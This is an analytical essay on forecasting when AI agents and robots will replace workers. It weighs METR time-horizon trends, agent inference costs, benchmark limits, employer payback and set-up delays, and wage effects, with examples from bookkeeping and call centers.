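Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year requires 5.6 doublings, which take 20 months at the recent pace or 40 months at the older one.

These dates are for a 50% success rate, and many employers need a higher one. The table assumes a 40-hour horizon, a k of 1 and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

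| Required success rate | Longest task now | Wait until 40-hour tasks reach that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | None |
| 80% | 10 hours | 7 months |
| 90% | 4.4 hours | 11 months |
| 99% | 24 minutes | 24 months |

So the choice of success rate can move the date by two years, even if everyone agrees on the trend.

Errors in the human timings matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the horizons with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months. The paper did not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best human testers, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

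Each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the recent pace more impressive, since today's models are well past 30 minutes.

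### Ord's case that agents are getting expensive

METR's headline figures show the best a model can do, almost regardless of cost. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* what an agent costs per hour of human work it completes. If that hourly cost is rising, the horizon trend shows what AI can do on an unlimited budget.

METR had charted how several models' horizons grew with spending per task. Every curve eventually becomes nearly flat. Ord drew lines of constant hourly cost across the chart. The line that just touches a model's curve marks the model's lowest hourly cost, which Ord calls its sweet spot. These costs ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

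Near the top of the curves, the hourly cost was much higher.

| Worker | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40, at its sweet spot | $13, where its curve flattens |
| GPT-5 | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40, at its sweet spot | $350, at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Human engineer | $120 | About the same on longer tasks |

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that METR's trend partly reflects rising spending, and concluded that practical use of agents would increasingly lag behind the trend.

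Ord acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that METR seems to have estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of o1, an older and expensive one. The OpenAI models might therefore be several times cheaper than their curves show. Those curves include the two cases in which an agent cost as much as a person or more.

If the $350 was right after all, an employer would have had to wait for the price to fall to $120. That would take about eight months if the price of a fixed capability falls fivefold a year, or about two years at Zhu's slower rate of 40% a year. Epoch AI objects that Ord compares only models that were state of the art when they were released, which leaves out how much cheaper the same performance becomes afterwards.

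### The reply

An agent's bill can rise because it does bigger tasks or because it gets less efficient. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that recent progress has raised bills mostly through bigger tasks. If an agent's bill goes from $2 to $20 because it does ten-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks, the employer still pays the same share of what a human would cost.

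A later analysis on the same blog tests this with METR's data. For each model, it takes successful runs on tasks about as long as the model's horizon and divides the token cost by what METR's human testers would have cost. The median ratio was around 3% for current models and had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

The author also calculated an "affordable" horizon, the longest task on which a model has at least a 50% chance of both succeeding and staying under a spending cap. With caps from a quarter to one thirty-second of the human cost, this horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. That is about as fast as the horizon without a cap, so rising spending can't explain much of the trend.

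The same data source gives both 3% and almost 300% of an engineer's pay. The reply attributes this gap to the step in Ord's method that divides the spending cap by the model's horizon. The cap is the most the model may spend on any task, which can exceed what it spends on a typical one. For example, suppose an agent finishes most 1.5-hour tasks for $2 but also finishes a few eight-hour tasks if it may spend $50. Those few successes raise the fitted curve, so the agent reaches its full horizon of, say, 1.5 hours only with the $50 cap. Ord's method then gives $33 an hour, although the agent never spent $50 on a 1.5-hour task.

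The gap was about this large for GPT-5, which completed one- to two-hour tasks for a median of $1.29, while Ord's method needs a cap of more than $10 to produce a horizon in that range. According to the reply, the method overstates the hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64 across models. An error that varies this much between models could also create a false trend.

This objection is convincing, but the 3% figure is also biased, because it counts only successful runs. Among tasks of the same length, agents probably succeed more often on the cheaper ones, and the employer also pays for failures. Take a two-hour task that costs $240 with a human engineer. A successful run at 3% costs $7.20. If half the runs fail and failures cost the same, each success costs $14.40, or 6% of the human cost. If a failed run costs five times as much as a successful one, each success costs $43.20, or 18%. Including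 failures did raise the cost ratios of o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are expensive, but it made little difference for most other models.

The cost estimates are also rough. Each is a run's total tokens multiplied by the average of the model's input and output prices, and METR ran the models inside different software. But these errors would have to be very large to bring the ratio near one. The reply is right on the main question, because agents did not get longer horizons by becoming more expensive relative to people.

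### What a 3% cost ratio implies

At 3% of a $120 hourly wage, inference costs $3.60 per human-equivalent hour. Halving the price of inference would save $1.80 an hour, or 1.5% of the wage. Few employers who have not yet replaced an engineer at that wage are waiting for so small a saving.

Checking the agent's work and redoing failed tasks cost far more than inference. The next table is based on a hypothetical employer who lets the agent try each task once and gives failed tasks to a person. In this example, inference costs 3% of what a person charges for the task, checking the result costs 10%, and half the attempts succeed.

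| Change | Total cost, as a share of the human cost |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Inference at half the price | 61.5% |
| Checking takes half the time | 58% |
| Success rate rises to 80% | 33% |

Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% saves twenty times as much as halving the price of inference. At the current pace of progress measured by METR, that increase takes about seven months if k is 1.

Cost limits how long a task is worth giving to the agent. With these numbers, the agent is worth trying whenever its success rate is above 13%, which on the same logistic curve means tasks up to 6.7 times its horizon. Halving the price of inference raises the limit by 15%, to 7.7 times the horizon, whereas doubling the horizon doubles the limit.

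An agent whose inference costs 3% of the engineer's pay could cost 33 times as much before inference alone matched that pay. If prices fall fivefold a year, a 33-fold drop takes about 2.2 years. A forecaster who knew only the price trend would have set the date of substitution far too early, because the agent was cheap enough long before it was good enough to replace the engineer.

Theoretical physics is an even more lopsided case. Chandra and colleagues (October 2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations. It got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. If the expert costs $100 an hour, the model costs under 0.4% as much as the expert for an eight-hour problem and under 3% for a one-hour problem. At those ratios, no plausible change in the price of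 inference matters. A physics department would need to know how much of a physicist's job consists of well-defined calculations, which the test doesn't measure.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the coding agents of top OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day. A researcher who costs $1 million a year costs about $4,300 per working day, so the agents' bill can be more than five times as large. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that this use, measured at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has recently doubled about every month.

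That doesn't contradict the 3%, because nobody knows how many human hours the same work would have taken. The agents may have done a month's work in that day, or run hundreds of experiments that no manager would have paid people to run. The researchers are still employed, so most of this spending probably adds to human labor. Still, the total bill can be very large even when the cost ratio per task is low.

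### The case against benchmarks

If capability determines when AI and robots replace workers, the forecast depends on whether benchmarks measure the capability that the work requires. There are good reasons to think that benchmarks overstate how well AI and robots can do the work.

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can grade, and developers can train models most easily on this kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an update by Kinniment and colleagues in which METR tried tasks that are harder to specify and grade. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks concern AI research, so the results are weak evidence about bookkeeping, but much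 office work also depends on judgment.

Records from real work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's own researchers use agents. Udinmwen reports that, without human help, the agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. METR's chart puts the task length at which agents succeed half the time at around 40 hours, more than ten times as long. Performance also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference.

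Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons at an 80% success rate. He finds that METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the best models available on September 1, he estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

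Naam derived the longer horizons in this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores; METR did not publish them. Real requests also include some that nobody could fulfill, which lowers the agents' success rate. Correcting for both problems could shrink the gap but is unlikely to close it, since the 46% that OpenAI measured needs no conversion and is also far below what METR's chart would predict.

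A gap like this only pushes back the forecast date, provided that real-work performance grows as fast as the test results. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. But Naam also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will lengthen every year, though four months of data is limited evidence that it will.

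Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index. This result comes from one small research organization, and an employer with lower standards might have been satisfied. Still, a forecaster could not have told from the index alone whether the models met Epoch AI's standard.

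Benchmarks also become less useful over time. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The time horizon has had a similar problem. METR (2026) wrote in January that its revised test suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. When a model solves nearly everything, its horizon is hard to estimate. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings.

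Newer benchmarks measure something closer to the work employers pay for. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) grades a change to a program on whether the project's maintainer would accept it, as well as on whether it passes automatic tests. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). A forecaster should prefer such a test to an easier one with a longer history, even though the newer test's history is too short to show a trend.

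High benchmark scores have not been followed by job losses on a matching scale either. This is weaker evidence than it seems against using benchmarks to time substitution, because employers may be slow to adopt AI.

### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts of capability have lately been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. The long-run trend alone implied a little less than 20 hours. Seven weeks later, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November the horizon was about a work week, near the top of her range, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its task suite by then.

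The choice of curve also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and scored them on data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models. This is a proper hindcast, but it tests forecasts of capability rather than of labor replacement.

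Older forecasts of automation from capability did worse. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton has since said he meant only image analysis. The usual mistake in this kind of forecast is to count a whole occupation as automated when a machine has learned one of its tasks.

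Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) is harder to judge. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on nine characteristics of those jobs, such as how much originality or manual dexterity they require, and applied it to 702 occupations. They concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

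Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs it would become technically possible to automate, and said they were not trying to predict how many jobs employers would actually automate. Many people have still held it against them that total US employment grew by about a seventh over the next ten years. Employment figures can hardly prove such a forecast wrong, but the forecast is also of little use for predicting when jobs will be automated. Their ranking of occupations by risk is easier to test. They gave developers of application software a risk of only about 4%, and software is now what AI agents do best.

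Cost curves have a better record at predicting costs, as Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts showed, but almost no record at predicting when machines replace labor. The closest example is ARK's forecast for industrial robots, which was wrong about both price and sales. BCG's price forecast was much more accurate.

Nobody has published a test of whether cost curves or capability benchmarks better predicted when machines replaced human labor. Claims that one is better, including those made here, therefore rest on reasoning about how the methods work and on scattered cases.

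### A test that could settle it

Such a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could start by drawing 200 tasks at random from a public list, such as the US government's O*NET database of occupations, with 100 done on a screen and 100 done by hand. If forecasters choose the tasks instead, they will choose famous successes, and both methods will look better than they are.

Each task needs a place, a wage and a standard of quality. "Legal work" is too vague, but "checking standard supply contracts for missing clauses at mid-sized firms in Ohio, to the standard of a second-year lawyer" would be specific enough.

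Four forecasts would then compete on every task:

| Forecast | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Cost curve | The machine's cost per unit of finished work, its trend and the wage |
| Benchmark | Time horizon or a similar score, its trend and the required success rate |
| Combined | The later of the cost date and the capability date |
| Baseline | Last year's rate of substitution, continued |

All four would give the probability that substitution has happened by the end of each year from 2027 to 2031. They would publish their formulas and data in advance and could not change them later. For a task that no machine can yet do, the cost forecaster would have to state a starting cost or lose points. This is fair because an employer faces the same problem.

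The outcome should be the share of the task's paid volume that machines complete without a person redoing it. Auditors who haven't seen the forecasts could measure this from employers' records, and count the task as substituted once the share passes 50%. Employment would be the wrong measure, because a firm can automate a task and keep the worker. The auditors should also record when a machine first met the quality standard and when it first cost less than the worker, because a forecast could be right about the year for the wrong reason.

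The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, suits this well. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if substitution has happened and 0 if it hasn't, averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. Suppose a task passes the 50% mark during 2029, and two forecasters had given these chances:

| By the end of | Outcome | Cost forecast | Benchmark forecast |
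|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 60% | 20% |
| 2028 | 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 2029 | 1 | 90% | 70% |
| Brier score | | 0.34 | 0.10 |

Always guessing 50% would score 0.25, so the cost forecast did worse than that on this task, even though it was the most confident in the year when it was right.

The 200 tasks would not be independent tests, because a single new model could bring dozens of them past the mark in the same month. Whichever method happened to predict the earliest dates that year would then score best on all of them. The researchers should therefore calculate the margin of error from groups of related tasks, and probably repeat the exercise with a new sample every year. They could get a quicker but weaker answer from a hindcast on work such as translation and transcription, if they also included tasks that people expected machines to take over but that machines did not.

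### Work on a screen

Until someone runs that test, a forecaster of screen-based work should start from capability. By the time an agent can do a task, it is usually already cheaper than a human worker, as both the 3% ratio and *TheoPhysEval* suggest. The forecaster should use the time horizon on real work, at the success rate the employer requires, rather than METR's headline number.

The two estimates give very different dates. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours and the employer needs an 80% success rate. With a test horizon of 40 hours and a k of 1, agents can already do tasks of up to 10 hours at that rate, so the chart implies the date has passed. If the limit is instead 12 minutes, Naam's figure for work inside OpenAI, agents still need 5.3 doublings to reach eight hours, which takes about 19 months at METR's current pace and about three years at the older one.

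Cost still affects the timing of substitution in a few cases: when wages are very low, when a task needs many long attempts, and when results are expensive to check. In the last case, the relevant cost is that of the human checker, which inference cost curves don't cover.

### Physical work

The illustrative $35,000 robot costs $13.50 per human-equivalent hour, or 48% of a warehouse worker's $28 hourly pay. Halving its total cost would save 24% of the wage, compared with 1.5% at a cost ratio of 3%. A leased Digit working at half human output still costs more than the worker it is meant to replace. For tasks robots can already do, such as carrying totes, a fall in cost can therefore determine when robots replace workers.

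Even here, the forecaster needs separate evidence on the robot's speed and its need for supervision, preferably records from working sites.

For tasks that no robot can yet do, such as rewiring an old house, forecasters first have to estimate when a robot will be able to do them, and they have little evidence to go on. METR has applied its method to self-driving, but with less robust data than it has for software. Forecasters can use a cost curve to estimate the price of a robot in 2030, but not whether that robot will be able to do the work.

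## From a cheaper machine to replaced workers and lower wages

Employers may wait years after the crossing date to buy a machine, because setting it up costs money and they have to fit it into the rest of the work. The effect on pay then depends on how customers respond to lower prices and on what else the workers can do.

### What the employer has to recover

Many employers want to recover the cost of buying and installing a machine long before it wears out. Suppose a machine reaches the crossing date at $30 an hour, of which $10 is purchase and installation spread over five years. An employer who wants to recover that $10 share within two years must count it as $25, which raises the total to $45 an hour. If the machine gets about 11% cheaper a year and pay rises by 1%, as in the earlier example, this employer will buy a little over three years after the crossing date.

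Falling prices give employers a reason to wait before buying robots. If a $100,000 robot will cost $89,000 next year, buying it now makes sense only if it saves at least $11,000 in the first year. A steep experience curve therefore makes robots cheaper than workers sooner, but also encourages employers to delay buying them.

Set-up costs weigh most on small employers. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure how much this matters for computer vision, AI that interprets images. They picked out 420 tasks in the O*NET database that a vision system might do, such as inspecting products for damage. They asked people who knew each job how accurate the work has to be. Then they estimated what a system that accurate would cost to build and run for five years, and compared that cost with what firms of different sizes pay people to do the task.

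Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of the job, so a camera system could save about $14,000 a year. A custom system costs about $1.77 million to set up and $243,000 a year to maintain. At the 5% interest rate they use, a bakery would need about 220 bakers to break even, excluding the cost of data and computing. Computing would cost the small bakery at most about $240 a year, so even free chips would not change its decision.

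Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US businesses. Svanberg and colleagues found that firms could profitably automate tasks that make up 23% of that pay. The 23% figure changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of exposed pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% |
| The system is worth twice as much as the worker | 30% |
| Data and computing are free, and a small team does the engineering | 49% |
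| One system per task serves the whole US economy | 88% |

As systems get cheaper, the share of exposed pay that is worth automating rises slowly. If costs fell by 50% a year from 2022, the share would reach half by 2026. If they fell by 10% a year, it would still be below half in 2042. The most that a system can cost and still be worth building ranges from less than $1,000 for some tasks to more than $100 million for others, so each halving of the cost adds only a few more tasks. The date when automating a task becomes cheaper than paying workers also depends on the firm, and a large firm can reach it many years before a small one.

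Svanberg and colleagues expect a burst of automation where it already saves money, then a slower roll-out as systems get cheaper or new business models appear, according to Brookings. One such business model, renting out shared AI models, has spread quickly. An employer can now pay by the token for a general-purpose model whose developer has spread the development cost over millions of customers. For office work, the last row of the table is therefore probably a better guide than the first. Svanberg and colleagues also noted that language models carry over to new settings better than vision models do. But each employer still has to connect the model to its own files and check its work.

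### Why firms automate part of a task

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a firm either automates a task or leaves it alone. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let the firm choose how much to automate. For the part of a task that AI can do, the firm looks for the lowest value of:

total cost = wages × (1 − share of the work AI takes over) + cost of an AI that accurate

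To estimate the second term, Li and colleagues trained an image model in 80 settings and measured how accuracy improved with more data, longer training and a larger model. Each addition helped less than the one before. They then converted accuracy into labor saved by measuring how much uncertainty the AI removes. For example, if the AI narrows 500 possible species to five, a zoologist has much less left to work out.

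For a yes-or-no question, a small system replaced 80% of the labor. A larger system, with 4 times the data, 5 times the training steps and 20 times the model size, replaced 91%. For a choice among 500 categories, the small system replaced 35% of the labor and the larger one replaced 75%.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how rising costs lead a firm to automate only part of a task. The firm pays $1 million a year in wages for the task. In the last column, ten such firms share one system.

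| Share of work AI takes over | Cost of the AI | Total cost, one firm | Total cost, ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 50% | $0.1 million | $0.6 million | $5.1 million |
| 80% | $0.2 million | $0.4 million | $2.2 million |
| 90% | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | $1.4 million |
| 100% | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

The single firm does best by automating 80% of the task and keeping people for the rest, because going from 80% to 90% would cost $200,000 and save $100,000 in wages. For the ten firms together, the same step saves $1 million, and full automation is the cheapest choice.

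Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their estimates for the US economy. If each firm builds its own systems, firms automate 10.8% of the exposed pay, of which 8.4 points come from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. If one system serves the whole economy, they automate 99.6%, and nearly all of it, 95.8 points, is full automation. (The 10.8% is not a sign that automation has become less attractive since the 23% estimate. The newer model counts only the visual part of each task and allows for tasks that need several systems.)

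Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their estimates support this only if firms don't share systems. Sharing within an industry group raises the automated share to 96.7%. They also tested only image models, and their evidence on how accurate the work must be comes from a survey in late 2023. The mechanism is sound, but how often it stops firms short of full automation depends on who pays for the last few points of accuracy.

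### Delays after the decision

Even an employer who wants the machine usually replaces workers gradually. The employer has already paid for its existing equipment, so the total cost of a new machine has to be lower than the cost of running the old one. Many employers also prefer not to lay people off. If 15% of the staff leave each year and the employer hires no one in their place, it takes more than four years for the headcount to halve.

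Rules and liability can delay substitution for longer. If the law or an insurer requires a licensed person to review every result, and a review takes a fifth as long as the task used to, the firm still pays a fifth of the old wage bill no matter how cheap the machine becomes.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace it would reach 50% in about three more years. Large employers are more likely to use AI, as we would expect from the studies of set-up costs. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) puts the share at 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

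Few of these businesses report any effect on jobs. When the Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had changed their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

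Both surveys took place before the strongest models of 2026 came out. They may also miss jobs that firms never created. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than growth before the pandemic would imply, a gap of about 4.5% of the expected total. The researchers attribute the gap to slower hiring rather than layoffs, but warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

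### How a cheaper machine can raise or lower pay

Suppose a bookkeeper charges a client $60 for two hours of work, or $30 an hour, with one hour spent entering invoices and the other giving advice. Software then becomes able to enter the invoices for $2. The bookkeeper can now serve twice as many clients in the same time, but has to lower the price to attract enough of them. After paying $2 for the software, the bookkeeper keeps the rest of the price for the hour of advice.

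| Extra clients for each 1% fall in price | Price at which the number of clients doubles | Bookkeeper's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $42 | $40 |
| 1% | $30 | $28 |
| 0.5% | $15 | $13 |

The software costs the same in every row, but pay rises by a third in one and falls by more than half in another. The difference comes entirely from how much more advice clients want when advice gets cheaper.

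Bookkeepers can also change jobs. If they could earn $25 an hour elsewhere, about a quarter of them would leave, and pay for the rest would rise from $13 to $25. In the first row, pay of $40 would attract newcomers. If they brought pay back down to $30, there would be about three-quarters more bookkeepers than before the software.

The effect on workers also depends on which task the machine takes. If the software gave the advice and left the invoices to people, many more people could do the remaining work, and its pay would probably drop. Autor and Thompson, whom Li and colleagues cite, argue more generally that automating the less expert part of a job raises the pay of those who keep it but reduces their number, and that automating the expert part does the opposite.

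### The evidence from industrial robots

Economists have tested these effects on industrial robots and reached different conclusions. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared about 700 local labor markets in the US between 1990 and 2007, which differed in how many jobs they had in industries that were adopting robots quickly. Because a booming factory might buy robots and hire people at the same time, they measured each industry's exposure by how fast European firms in that industry were adopting robots. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points, a loss of roughly three jobs per robot, and lowered wages by 0.42%.

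Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth and lowered the prices of the goods produced. Robots did not significantly reduce total employment, but they reduced the share of work done by low-skilled workers.

Both studies use the International Federation of Robotics' robot counts, so different counts don't explain their disagreement. Comparing places is a good way to detect local job losses, but it can miss the benefit of cheaper cars, which goes to customers all over the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore needed a model of trade between places to estimate the national effects, which are only about half as large as the local ones. Graetz and Michaels looked at more countries and found no significant loss of employment, but there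 may still have been some. The evidence that robots hurt the workers they competed with most directly is stronger than the evidence that they did or didn't hurt everyone else.

The national effects were small because the US added only about one robot per thousand workers over that period. Private employers in the US eliminate about 11% of jobs in a normal year and create slightly more, according to figures cited by Svanberg and colleagues. Nobody knows whether the estimates would hold for fifty robots per thousand workers, or for robots that could do far more kinds of work.

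### When machines can do every task

The displaced workers in all these examples move to tasks that machines can't do. If machines could do every task, no such tasks would be left. The pessimists' best argument is that no employer will pay a person $30 for an hour of work that a machine does equally well for $5, so if firms can keep making more machines, the wage for that work falls to about $5.

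The economist Trammell replies in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that this argument holds for a single occupation but not necessarily for the whole economy. If an hour of machine time can produce a great deal, the machine's owner can charge a lot for it. Suppose computing is scarce and the chips needed for an hour of this work could earn $50 doing something else. The machine then costs $50 an hour, and a person could charge almost as much for the same work.

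Trammell compares several simple models of the economy. The next table gives numerical examples for three of them, in which the amount of labor stays fixed and the productive power of machines grows 100-fold.

| Assumption | Total output | Wage | Wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can replace people, but the two still help each other a little | 4 → 121 | 2 → 11 | 50% → 9% |
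| Machines are perfect substitutes for people | 2 → 101 | 1 → 1 | 50% → 1% |
| Perfect substitutes, and land and materials are limited | 1.4 → 10 | 0.35 → 0.05 | 25% → 0.5% |

In all three cases, output grows enormously and the share paid as wages falls sharply. The wage rises more than fivefold in the first row, stays the same in the second and falls by 86% in the third. The first row could apply if people go on wanting human carers, teachers or performers, because machines would then never be perfect substitutes. The last row describes a world with so many robots that each extra worker, human or robot, has few natural resources to work with. Trammell thinks this effect is weak today, since natural resources receive only a small share of output, but it may not stay weak after a 100-fold increase in machines.

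Wages can also fall without any shortage of resources. Owners can use machines to help people work or run them without people. If machines become more productive on their own, owners shift more of them to that use, which leaves workers with fewer tools. In a version of Trammell's model that gives machines and labor equal weight, doubling the productivity of machines that work alone cuts wages in half.

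Korinek and Suh (2024) calculated that wages would settle at a low level if machines became perfect substitutes for people. Trammell objects that they had to choose which features of today's economy to hold constant, and that other equally reasonable choices could give almost any wage. According to Trammell, Korinek agrees that nothing in particular justifies their choice. The low wage in their calculation therefore results mostly from what they assumed.

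The timing can matter more to workers than where wages end up. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) models an economy in which robots compete with workers but make buildings and other equipment more valuable. Robots push wages down at first. Investors respond by adding more buildings and equipment, which eventually raises wages, but in the benchmark model the recovery can easily take generations. Output per person rises by 30 to 240% in the long run across the paper's models, so a country could get much richer while many of its workers spent their whole careers on lower pay.

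### Call centers

Customer support is a good place to look for early effects, because the work is done on a screen or by phone and AI already does some of it well. Global call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It has fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, after more than a decade without such a fall. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

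In the Philippines, however, contact centers and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) points out that this growth does not rule out job losses from AI, since firms might have hired more people without it. The number comes from an industry association that presents AI as good for the sector (Ayeng, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, 2026).

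Both trends can be real, since companies may be moving calls from expensive countries to cheaper ones. AI can make that easier by helping agents with language. The economist Emma Harrington suggested this to Fortune (2026), which notes that an early translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. Where agents' wages are lower, the machine also has to be cheaper to compete with them. But the Philippine figure covers 2025 and a wider range of work, and Revelio Labs finds that call center jobs in middle-income countries have stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) also reports slower job growth in the Philippines despite rising revenue.

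The decline in employment is modest compared with what AI can do. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped support agents resolve 15% more issues an hour. If the number of issues stayed the same, call centers would need 13% fewer agents. Employment has fallen by less than half of that, at about 2% a year. The chief executive of TaskUs, which runs call centers, has said AI agents could cut support costs by 25 to 50%.

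The pay of people who leave call center work is a clearer warning. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who move take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success, software or data jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13% higher. Like the bookkeepers, call center workers depend on what they can earn elsewhere, which for most of them is less than they earn now.

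### From a crossing date to a range of dates

If substitution again means that machines do half of a task's paid volume, a forecaster needs a separate range for each step between the crossing and substitution. In the next table, the first row comes from the earlier example of a machine that costs $50 per human-equivalent hour, with correlated shocks. The other rows are illustrative guesses, which a forecaster should replace with evidence from the relevant industry. In each row, the true value is meant to have a one-in-ten chance of being earlier than the early value and a one-in-ten chance of being later than the late value.

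| Step | Early | Central | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine becomes cheaper than the worker | 2.2 years | 4.2 years | 9.9 years |
| Savings satisfy the employer's payback rule | 0 more years | 2 | 4 |
| Employers install it and meet legal requirements | 0.5 more years | 1.5 | 4 |
| Machines take over half the work as staff leave | 1 more year | 3 | 6 |
| Simple total | 3.7 years | 10.7 years | 23.9 years |

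The simple totals for the early and late columns are too extreme, because the four steps are unlikely to all go quickly or all go slowly. If the steps are independent, the forecaster can square each step's distance from its central estimate, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a range of about 7 to 18 years, compared with 2 to 10 for the crossing alone. If one cause affects several steps, as a much better robot would, the true range lies between this one and the simple totals.

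For office work, the capability date replaces the crossing date, and the payback row mostly disappears because the employer rents the agent instead of buying it. One estimate, based on performance inside OpenAI, is that agents will become good enough at an eight-hour task in 19 months. If that is right, the central estimates for the other two delays put substitution about six years away. Employers with high staff turnover could replace workers much sooner.

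The forecaster should also give separate dates for large and small employers, and say what share of the task machines will eventually do. If automating 80% of the task is cheapest, a date for full replacement makes no sense.

Forecasting jobs or pay also requires estimates of how much more customers will buy as the price falls and what the workers could earn elsewhere. In the bookkeeping example, software takes over the invoices in every case, but the number of bookkeepers can rise by three-quarters or fall by a quarter.
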